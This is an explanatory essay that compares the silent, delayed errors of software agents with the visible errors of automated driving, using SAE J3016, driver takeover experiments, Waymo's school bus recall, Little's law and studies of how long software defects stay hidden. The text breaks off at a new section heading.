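# Silent and delayed errors in software agent work, compared with the visible errors of driving

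## What the driving standard expects a human to notice

A software agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as editing code, changing database records or analysing data. It may take dozens of steps before a person looks at the result. Many people who build and study these agents describe how work and monitoring are divided between the agent and a human with levels borrowed from SAE J3016. This car industry standard defines six levels of driving automation by the roles of the human and the system.

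The levels suit driving partly because a car's mistakes usually show within seconds. When the car drifts over a line or brakes too late, the person in the driver's seat can see or feel it. An agent's mistakes may not show at all. A bug, an altered record or a wrong analysis can sit for weeks in a system that appears to work normally, giving a supervisor no sign of failure. So it matters when a supervisor can reasonably be expected to catch an error, and which checks could catch it instead. J3016 requires less of a driver than people tend to assume.

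### The driving task and its levels

The latest edition of the standard, J3016, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in January 2014 and prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization. A revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute.

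J3016 is about automating the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, which includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The definition excludes scheduling the trip and choosing destinations and waypoints. SAE International takes this division from 1985 work by J. A. Michon, which separates strategic effort (whether, when and where to go) from tactical effort (when to overtake, what speed to hold) and operational effort (split-second corrections to steering and braking). Only the tactical and operational parts count as the dynamic driving task, and they happen quickly, with feedback from the road after nearly every action.

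The levels then divide that task, and the watching that goes with it, between human and machine.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Watching the automation | Noticing vehicle faults | Taking over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | – | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
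| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system can drive. A Level 4 system is restricted to set limits, such as place, weather and speed, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could. The larger change is between Levels 2 and 3, when the human stops watching.

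### Supervising, and being ready for an alarm

SAE International uses different words for the attention it asks of people on either side of that break. A driver *supervises* a Level 1 or 2 feature while it is running, which means monitoring how it performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing the rest of the driving task. In the standard's example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is failing to hold its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. No alert prompts the driver, who is expected to watch for such failures for as long as the feature is running.

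*Receptivity* requires much less. It is a person's ability to turn their attention reliably and appropriately to a stimulus, even if they weren't watching for it. For example, people hear a fire alarm without monitoring one. Level 3 depends on this ability. Its *fallback-ready user* is qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to "evident" vehicle failures that force a takeover. This user doesn't have to supervise. After a request to intervene, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the user can take over in an orderly way.

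The standard defines *system failure* more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The term doesn't cover brief lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature caused by its design limits. For example, it is a system failure when a camera can no longer detect lane markings. If a lane-centring feature briefly loses track of the lane in a bend too tight for it, that is a design limit, and the supervising driver has to deal with it.

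This exclusion is awkward for software agents because an agent can produce a wrong result without any malfunction. The model runs, the tools respond, and the record saves, but the value in it is wrong. In J3016's terms, that looks much more like a lapse than a failure. Someone actively checking the work might catch the error, but someone who is only ready to respond to an alarm won't, because there will be no alarm.

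### The tyre and the mirror

Two examples in the standard show the limits of what a receptive user is expected to notice. In one, a Level 3 system is driving in stop-and-go traffic when the left front tyre blows out. The car pulls sharply to the left, and the user feels it, takes over and steers onto the shoulder. In the other, a Level 3 system is driving on a free-flowing highway when the glass falls out of the left side mirror. The user doesn't notice, and SAE International doesn't expect them to, because the failure "is not apparent, and does not adversely affect" the system's driving.

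That excuse has two grounds, which are that the missing mirror glass is hidden and that it is harmless for the moment. Neither applies to a burst tyre, which is both evident and harmful. Software often produces failures that are hidden but harmful. Suppose an agent swaps two columns while importing a price list. The import finishes, the prices look plausible, and customers start paying the wrong amounts without any obvious sign of a fault, such as the pull of a car with a burst tyre.

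The standard does account for failures that a human couldn't perceive, by making the system responsible for detecting them. From Level 3 up, the system monitors its own driving. When a radar sensor in a Level 3 car stops detecting objects reliably, the user may have no way to tell, so the system issues the request to intervene and slows down while it waits. From Level 4 up, the system also monitors the vehicle. SAE International gives the example of a sticking brake caliper that makes the car drift out of its lane. With a Level 2 feature running, the driver notices the drift and corrects it. At Level 4, the system detects and corrects the drift, then continues in a reduced mode until it can stop safely.

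This leaves nobody at Level 3 to notice an automation error that the system fails to diagnose and the user can't feel. The gap is small in driving, because a car that steers wrongly will usually soon do something a person can feel. A database with a wrong price in it can go on answering queries indefinitely without any such sign of the error.

The missing mirror can also cause trouble later. The system can drive without it, but a user who takes over ten minutes later will look for it when changing lanes. The example covers only the driving the system does before the handover. The fault is harmless until circumstances change, as many software faults are.

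J3016 describes people's roles and makes no claim about how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. Researchers have studied performance separately by testing drivers in simulators. According to SAE International, manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify that level. A company that labels its agent "Level 3" has therefore stated what it wants its staff to do without establishing whether they can do it.

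### The levels applied to agents

The best-known borrowing for programming came in January 2026 from the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, who proposed levels of AI-assisted software development. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, lists six of them, numbered from 0:

- Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", where a person accepts or pastes in snippets.
- At Level 1 the AI is an intern who writes unimportant pieces under full review.
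- At Level 2 it is a junior developer, and the human still reviews every line.
- At Level 3 the AI writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time reviewer.
- At Level 4 the human works on specifications and plans while agents do the work.
- Level 5 is the "dark software factory", a black box that turns specifications into software, and Willison had met one small team there that never looks at its code.

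Another post with the same title, *The Five Levels*, quotes Shapiro tracing the idea to a relative of J3016, the levels that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published in 2013. Shapiro's levels don't correspond to SAE's, although both scales run from 0 to 5, which invites people to match them. *weeknote 2026 11* (2026) quotes Shapiro comparing Level 3, with its days full of code review, to "a Waymo with a safety driver", and Level 4 to a robotaxi that leaves its passenger free to do something else. Reading every change, however, is supervision, which J3016 requires at Levels 1 and 2 but not at Level 3. A robotaxi with a safety driver isn't a Level 3 vehicle under the standard either. If its maker designed the system for Level 4, it stays Level 4 during testing, no matter how closely the test driver watches.

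*Data Agents* (2026) sets out six levels, inspired by J3016, for agents that manage and analyse data. Its Level 3 agents run whole data pipelines "under human supervision". A manager who knows the car scale could read "Level 3" on such a product and wrongly conclude that staff may look away until it alerts them. Staff could then miss mistakes that trigger no alert.

In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, Phoenix proposes a different reading of Shapiro's scale, in which the level is a property of the code repository rather than of the developer or the model. On that view, a team can stop checking the agent's work when the repository contains something that can tell right work from wrong, but not merely because the model is stronger. This reading seems more useful because it focuses on what would catch the agent's mistakes rather than on how clever the agent is.

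*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its five levels by the user's role, the same approach J3016 takes. The operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. The collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. The consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no means of taking control. The agent contacts the approver only when it meets something it can't resolve alone, such as a missing password, a dead end or a consequential action that needs approval. The observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

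The approver is the closest equivalent here to J3016's fallback-ready user, and the agent's call for help is the closest to a request to intervene. The call for help works for problems that stop the agent, but a wrong figure in a finished table doesn't stop it, so the approver never hears of the error. Feng and colleagues list two related open questions: how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to keep a disengaged user from approving requests without checking them.

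In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user acts as approver, the agent decides which datasets to download and analyse. This is like choosing a car's waypoints, which J3016 leaves outside the driving task. An agent that picks an unsuitable dataset can carry out every later step correctly and still deliver a wrong report, and a person watching those steps would see competent work. Feng and colleagues also note that, with their most autonomous agents, simple errors can compound from step to step when no user intervenes.

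Feng and colleagues measure levels differently from J3016. They propose an "assisted evaluation", which runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no human help, then adds help in stages until the agent passes a set score, and assigns the level from the amount of help it needed. This works because a benchmark comes with an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a test, a known answer or an expert. Daily work often has no oracle available, and the amount of help an agent needed on a benchmark doesn't establish who will notice its mistakes in that work.

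Borrowing from the driving standard has spread well beyond programming. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels to AI agents in 2025. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' roles to sort a company's agents by risk, and cites J3016 as showing that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) extends the comparison to recovery. In J3016, a car in trouble ends up in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, ideally off the road. The driver doesn't lose the miles already covered. The AAM/5C model replaces this stop with a rollback to a stable state, which is a good remedy for an error found promptly. Rollback gets much harder when the error is three weeks old, because someone must first establish which state was still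 sound, and restoring it also discards three weeks of correct work.

### Silent, delayed and latent errors

Discussions of hidden mistakes use the words silent, delayed and latent almost interchangeably. They describe different things, and different checks catch them.

A *silent error* produces no alert, crash or other signal when it happens. Suppose an agent updating supplier details pastes one supplier's bank account number into another supplier's record. The number is valid, so the form accepts it and the save succeeds.

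A *delayed error* does its harm well after the action that caused it. Suppose an agent short of disk space switches off the nightly backup. The error is not silent, because the system displays a warning at once, but somebody dismisses the warning. Nothing bad happens until a disk fails four months later, when there is no recent copy to restore.

A *latent defect* is a fault in code or data that nobody has discovered yet. For example, a date routine that mishandles 29 February is latent from the day someone adds it to the program until someone finds it, perhaps by reading the code or because the payroll breaks in a leap year.

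An error can also be silent without being delayed. Suppose, in the supplier example, that the payment run goes out one minute after the account number is changed. The money goes to the wrong company, but nothing signals the error until the unpaid supplier writes five weeks later. *Detection latency*, the time between making an error and discovering it, is five weeks here, although the harm came after one minute. A check that relies on visible trouble would still have missed the error a month later. Comparing the new account number with the supplier's own invoice would have caught it before the payment.

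### How many errors stand undiscovered

Detection latency matters so much because it multiplies. Little's law, a result in queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, relates the number of items in a system to how fast they arrive and how long they stay. In a shop, the average number of customers inside equals the arrival rate times the average visit. Undiscovered errors behave like those customers. They arrive when someone makes them and leave when someone finds them:

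undiscovered errors standing at any time = errors made per day × mean detection latency in days

The law holds for long-run averages in any system that has settled down, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

An agent that changes 200 records a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes one error a day. If people find the errors after 21 days on average, the database contains about 21 wrong records at any time, and other people and programs are relying on them. If a car's automation makes one error an hour and the driver notices it in 3 seconds, the average number of unnoticed errors is 3 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds, or about 0.0008, so the chance of an unnoticed error at any given moment is roughly 1 in 1,200.

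The figures are invented for illustration. The car in this example makes 24 times as many errors per hour as the agent, but the agent has about 25,000 times as many undiscovered errors at any given time, entirely because its errors take longer to discover.

By the same formula, halving the agent's error rate reduces the number of undiscovered wrong records from 21 to 10.5, and finding errors after one day instead of 21 reduces it to 1. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a day at the original error rate and latency, the number rises to 210. If an agent's volume of work grows faster than its error rate falls, its undiscovered errors can increase even as it becomes more accurate.

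An average of 21 days can result from very different situations. Every error might surface in about three weeks, at the monthly close of the accounts, or people might find 95% of errors after a day and the other 5% after about 400 days. The stock of wrong records is 21 in both cases, but in the second, about 20 of them contain errors that take about 400 days to find. A supervisor there sees nearly every error found by the next day, and could reasonably believe that the checks work well.

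Some errors are never discovered, and Little's law gives no steady number for them because they keep accumulating. If one in ten of this agent's errors is never found, the database gains about 36 permanently wrong records a year, in addition to those not yet discovered. The count also excludes copies. When a second program reads a wrong price and writes it into an invoice, two records need correcting, but the count includes only one error.

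## Drivers facing automation failures that give no warning

Researchers have tested how well people inside a car notice its errors when it gives no alert. The results depend heavily on what people are doing when the failure starts.

### Watching for a drift

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues put 20 University of Leeds staff and students in a driving simulator and told them to make sure an automated car stayed within the road edges. The researchers later excluded one person who kept moving the wheel while the automation was driving. The simulator had a fixed base, so people could see the car drift but couldn't feel it. The car travelled at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) on an empty road 3 metres wide, which ran straight for two seconds and then curved steadily.

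Each 15-second trial contained a failure. Between five and nine seconds in, the computer added a constant bias to the car's turning rate, so the car stopped following the bend and drifted towards one edge. The bias built up over half a second to avoid a jolt that would reveal the failure, and no alert sounded. Mole and colleagues graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver did nothing. These times ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds across 28 different failures. Drivers took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. In half of their 192 trials, they also did a memory task, listening for target letters among other sounds.

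Drivers without the memory task were still inside the lane every time they took over, though in some of the gentlest drifts the trial ended before they took over. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road nine times after the driver had taken control.

How much time drivers had left when they took over fits a straight line, with both times in seconds:

time left before leaving the lane at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at failure

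Take a failure that gives the driver 4.7 seconds. The line predicts 0.33 + 0.36 × 4.7, or about 2.0 seconds left at takeover, so the driver responded after about 2.7 seconds. The same sum for the four failures that Mole and colleagues repeated most often gives these averages:

| Time available at failure | Time left at takeover | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
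| 7.1 s | 2.9 s | 4.2 s |
| 9.6 s | 3.8 s | 5.8 s |

For each extra second available, drivers responded about 0.64 seconds later, so the time left when they responded grew by only 0.36 seconds. It would have grown by the full second if they had reacted a fixed time after the failure, and not at all if they had waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge.

Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers respond to error that has built up over time. In a simplified version, a driver who reacts once the car has been half a metre off course for two seconds would also react once it has been a quarter of a metre off for four seconds. On this account, drivers take longer to react to a gentle drift, but the car is less far off course when they do. This kind of detection requires an error that stays visible.

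The memory task reduced drivers' safety margin by about a tenth of a second and made their steering corrections about 12% smaller. Even without the task, responses varied considerably, mostly from one trial to the next for the same driver, so a supervisor who usually reacts in time will sometimes be late.

To estimate what this would mean on real roads, Mole and colleagues simulated many hypothetical drivers and counted a takeover as too late if it happened with less than half a second left. For a failure that gives drivers 2 seconds to respond, they predict that 1.3% of cars would leave the lane if the drivers were attentive, and 4.4% if they were doing the memory task. They call these figures a best case because their participants met a failure every 15 seconds, on an empty road, with little else to look at.

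A small delay in the driver's response makes the predicted outcome much worse. If a car stops turning on a typical British motorway bend, it leaves its lane in about 2.7 seconds. An attentive driver would have 1.3 seconds to spare, according to the fitted line. Earlier research on announced takeovers found that people who had never experienced one were about a second slower. That delay would leave only 0.3 seconds, less than the half second needed. Mole and colleagues predict that the car would then leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures, and a typical rural bend allows even less time. The true figure could be lower, because drivers in a real car might feel the drift sooner than people in a fixed simulator.

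### Reading email while the car drifts

People had much less reason to watch in an experiment at the Lausitzring, a German test track. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes how the vehicle inspection company and the university TU Dresden took 49 people on a 40-minute drive in a car they believed was driving itself at Level 3. In fact, a safety driver in the passenger seat controlled it with a joystick, hidden by a partition. The participants could do what Level 3 allows, such as answering emails or reading a book.

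After several uneventful laps, the car asked each person to take over, either for no apparent reason or with a message about a sensor malfunction. A few minutes later it drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without any warning. Nobody took over in time and safely. Six people took over late and just kept the car from leaving its lane completely, while 40 acted too late or did not react at all. (Those counts cover 46 of the 49 people.)

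The same people did far better when the car alerted them to take over. On average, they had their hands on the wheel and were ready to drive after 5.1 seconds. Receptivity, the ability to respond to an alert without watching for one, mostly worked when there was an alert, but a slow drift without one did not interrupt their reading.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers spent about 44% of their time looking at the road or the car's controls after the first takeover request, up from 35% before it. But a silent drift can begin and end in the time it takes to read an email. After the drift, the share rose to 54%, so drivers still spent nearly half their time looking elsewhere.

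The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to attention. The Leeds drivers were told to watch and knew that failures were coming. People on the track were allowed to look away, and their car had driven well for several laps. An earlier track experiment, described in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), comes closer to isolating the effect of attention. It exposed 36 people to three unannounced failures, in which the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there. Some participants only had to monitor the car and intervene when necessary, while the others also had a visually demanding task on a tablet.

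In the tablet group, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed, depending on the automation failure, compared with 24% to 61% among people who were only monitoring. Paying attention roughly doubled the chance of success, but the monitoring group still fell far short of the perfect record in Leeds. That record probably depended heavily on how often the Leeds drivers met a failure.

### What an alert or a display adds

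Alerting drivers to an automation failure may improve how they drive after taking over more than how quickly they take over. *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence and Scenario Criticality* (Alambeigi and McDonald, 2023) compared silent and alerted failures in a simulator at two levels of urgency. Without an alert, drivers took over only slightly later on average. But they then came closer to a collision and manoeuvred more harshly, by amounts that mattered for safety, so measuring reaction times alone would have missed most of the harm.

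A car that doesn't detect its own failure can't raise an alert, but it can show the driver which objects it has detected and what path it plans to take. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested such displays in *From Awareness to Intent*, with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Some drivers saw coloured boxes projected around every detected object, some saw a green line marking the planned path, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each driver then faced six silent failures. For example, a pedestrian might step out with no box around them, or the green line might run straight through a construction zone.

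Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures analysed. They did much better by day than at night, and better when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first. The displays had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than those with no display, and better awareness was associated with success, which suggests an indirect benefit. With 12 people per display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a direct effect.

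The green line raised drivers' trust in the car without significantly improving their awareness. This is worrying in a display meant for failures, because the line looks much the same when it runs through a pedestrian the car has not detected. The boxes gave drivers something to compare with the road, provided they could notice when a box was missing. Wang and colleagues also let every participant practise on a silent failure beforehand, which most car owners never do.

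### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

None of these experiments tests what happens after months of good driving by the automation. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks supervision gets worse as the automation gets better. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a car that stops by itself at stop signs. If it misses half of them, the driver stays ready to brake, but if it stops correctly at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The example is hypothetical, but it fits the experiments' findings on people who don't expect a failure.

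Koopman disputes the idea that naming a responsible human makes a system safe. J3016 describes driver monitoring as useful at Level 2 but does not require it. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Koopman argued that a car that meets only the standard's minimum requirements is unlikely to be safe. J3016 is not presented as a safety standard, so this criticism applies mainly to people who treat it as one.

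Level 3 users, by contrast, may get no warning from the system of an "evident" vehicle failure. Koopman doubts that failures evident to an engineer are evident to everyone else, because he has seen people keep driving on a completely flat tyre. Someone absorbed in a film may also miss such a failure. Even a driver who feels a wheel come off at speed may hit another car before regaining control.

Koopman proposes that Level 2 cars manage the driver's attention. The car should track whether the driver is watching, prevent the automation from engaging if they aren't, and come to a safe stop if they don't respond to alerts. It should also enforce its own limits on weather and road type, since a driver can't judge exactly when haze becomes fog. Koopman would count a sudden swerve that no ordinary driver could correct as a design defect, whoever was supposed to be supervising. These measures would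 help with a drift, but less with errors that an attentive driver has no reason to recognise as errors.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Some driving errors don't push the car off course. In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. A car that moves off too soon may still drive smoothly. In 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly moved off too soon with nobody in the driver's seat.

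The first public evidence was footage of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, which the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired in September (Michigan Public, 2025). The road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the incident. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report prompted the investigation. The car had stopped at first, then driven around the front of the bus and past children getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

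In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras had already recorded Waymo cars passing buses illegally. The school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. By December 2025 the district had videos of 20 illegal passes, going back to the first week of classes in August. The cameras had apparently recorded the earliest at least three weeks before anyone looked for a pattern.

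In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo reported that its fleet monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

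The sensors worked and the car carried out its decision correctly, so it had no malfunction to report. A feature became dangerous when engineers changed another part of the program, a common way for software to fail. Waymo says the feature had not caused this behaviour before.

After the repair, the cars no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that the company would not suspend service in school districts despite a request from Texas authorities.

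Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin's bus cameras were still recording violations after the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of these cases. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant made this error even though the car had asked the right question at the right moment, a prompt that silent failures don't give.

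In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. The inquiry does not establish that the repair failed, and some of the later passes may have had other causes, as the wrong answer in January suggests. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't work out how the rate has changed.

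A driving error can still be easier to recognise than a software error, but only if someone is watching. When a car drifts, a person watching the road can see it within seconds without consulting any other record. Someone looking at a wrong price in a database may need an invoice or a contract to see that it's wrong. But a driver who is reading email won't see the car drift. In the school bus incidents, bystanders could see the error but had no way to stop the car, and Waymo and the school district had to find the pattern afterwards in logs and camera footage.

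## How long software defects stay hidden, and whether late discovery costs more

In October 2025, Waymo traced its school bus errors to a software release from August. Many software defects last far longer. In large open-source programs, a typical security flaw stays in the code for about three years before someone fixes it. One bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lasted 19 years.

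### Working out when a defect began

People can't log a defect before they notice it, so researchers use the project's history to work out when it was introduced. Most projects use a version control system such as Git, which stores every change to the code as a dated "commit". The commit that fixed a defect is usually easier to find than the one that introduced it.

The usual method, SZZ, is named after the initials of the three researchers who proposed it in 2005. It starts from the lines that the repair deleted or changed, uses Git's "blame" command to find the earlier commit that last changed each line, and treats those commits as the likely origin of the defect. Suppose a repair in June changes "price minus tax" to "price plus tax", and the previous change to that line was in January. SZZ then gives the defect a lifetime of five months.

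The method can mislead in several ways. If a colleague only re-indented the line in April, a simple version of SZZ will wrongly identify the April commit as the defect's origin. If the repair only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of Linux repairs and origins that the kernel's developers had recorded. They found that 17.47% of the repairs were "ghost commits", which SZZ can't trace.

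A repair may also touch lines of very different ages, so the estimated lifetime of a defect depends on which date the researcher picks. For 549 Android vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) reports a mean minimum lifetime of 883 days and a mean maximum of 1,350 days. Some vulnerabilities have no single right date because they result from several commits. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that it takes at least four commits on average to introduce a vulnerability.

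Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested several rules for estimating when a vulnerability entered the code, using 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins security teams and researchers had already traced. One rule, which picks the commit that `git blame` returns most often, was right about 40% of the time. Its inventors had reported 96% accuracy after checking a sample by hand.

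Alexopoulos and colleagues instead averaged the dates, weighting each commit by how often git blame identified it. If git blame identifies a January 2015 commit three times and a January 2019 commit once, the estimate is January 2016. On average, this method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days, but the errors for individual vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 933 days. This makes it nearly useless for dating one flaw, though it works reasonably well for the average of a large group. For the average of 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error is about 176 days either way.

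Linux provides a second source of dates. Since October 2013, its developers' standard practice has been to add a "Fixes" tag to each repair, naming the commit that caused the bug. Someone who understands the bug identifies that commit, so the tag should be more reliable than tracing lines automatically. But many repairs have no tag, and some quickly caught bugs leave no separate repair. In *Fixes tags in networking*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, error27 (2025) explained that many kernel teams now fold an early repair into the original commit, while the networking team doesn't. The networking team also began to insist on the tags sooner, so comparing its bugs with those of other teams is risky.

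AI agents may trace defects to their origin more accurately. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that reads a bug's fix, then searches older versions of the code for the change that introduced the bug. The agent scored at least 9 percentage points higher than all previous methods on F1, a measure that penalizes both false matches and missed ones.

### Years in the code

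Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their method to 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They linked 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to repairs and could estimate a lifetime for 5,436 of them. The mean was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Projects differed widely:

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 758 | 585 |
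| Firefox (web browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump (network monitoring) | 3,169 | 3,236 |

These lifetimes run from the commit that introduced the flaw to the one that fixed it, so they include the time people spent preparing the repair. For flaws that last years, this probably makes little difference.

For all but the oldest flaws, the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every vulnerability had the same chance of being fixed each day, regardless of its age. The mean lifetime is 1,501 days, so that daily chance is about 1 in 1,500. The distribution implies that 22% of these vulnerabilities are fixed within a year, 30% last more than five years and 9% last more than ten. It also implies that a flaw already five years old will last another four years on average, the same as a new one.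 Years of apparently normal service are therefore weak evidence that old code is sound.

Ordinary bugs seem to surface sooner. Qu (2026) used "Fixes" tags to match 125,183 Linux kernel fixes with the commits that introduced the bugs, and reported the results in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a post on a venture fund's blog. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The longest lasted 20.7 years, which is about the maximum this method can show because the kernel's Git history begins in April 2005, so some of the oldest bugs may be older.

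That mean is less than half the Linux figure in the table, partly because the two analyses cover different bugs. Developers often fix a bug before the next release, and such bugs rarely enter the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues used. A security flaw may also cause no trouble in normal use, so users have nothing to report.

The 19-year-old bug shows how a defect can stay hidden in heavily used code. In August 2006, a developer fixed a fault in Linux's network filtering code that could make the system freeze. The fix introduced a new bug that could make the kernel count the same use of a record twice. The kernel frees a record's memory only when its count returns to zero, so a record counted twice was never freed. Memory leaked slowly, and some clean-up operations could eventually hang. To reproduce the problem, a developer had to run one particular test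 in a loop for about 20 minutes. Developers fixed the bug in August 2025 by adding a single missing condition.

Qu found that race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average, with a median of 2.6. Bugs in which a program tries to use a missing object, often crashing as a result, lasted 2.2 years on average, with a median of 0.7. This fits the idea that bugs with a clear signal are found sooner, but Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in developers' messages. Alexopoulos and colleagues, who studied only vulnerabilities and used broader categories, found no significant difference in how long different types lasted within Linux.

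Some bugs stay hidden for years even when software is tested automatically. Syzbot, which continuously tests the Linux kernel with generated inputs, reported more than 6,700 bugs over seven years. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian found in *SyzRetrospector* that 25% of the bugs took longer than 738 days to find.

### The defects that nobody has found

All of these datasets include a bug only once someone has fixed it, so they leave out defects that are still hidden. The measured lifetimes therefore can't provide the true mean latency, which is needed to estimate the number of undiscovered errors with Little's law.

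Suppose a program has 100 defects. People find 50 of them after an average of one year, and the other 50 stay hidden, so the measured mean lifetime is one year. Then a new tool finds 20 of the hidden defects, each ten years old, and the mean rises to about 3.6 years. This makes the program's record look worse, even though it now has fewer defects.

In the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the average age of vulnerabilities at repair rose by about 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that developers were adding new flaws at a steady rate than that they were clearing a backlog of old flaws while adding fewer new ones, because the distribution of ages kept its exponential shape as it stretched. GitHub likewise reasoned in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that open-source software probably contains many undiscovered vulnerabilities, since they are found long after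 they are introduced.

Recent bugs raise the opposite problem, because they haven't existed long enough to have stayed hidden for many years. Qu reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. The 0% probably reflects missing tags more than slow discovery, because developers who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so before "Fixes" tags became standard and probably didn't tag the fix.

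The 69% will probably fall, too, because it is based only on the 11,090 bugs from 2022 known so far. Developers found about 7,650 of those within a year. If they find another 2,000 bugs from that year in the coming years, the share will drop to 58%. Linux developers may well be catching bugs faster, as Qu argues, but these figures exaggerate the improvement.

### Code written by AI agents

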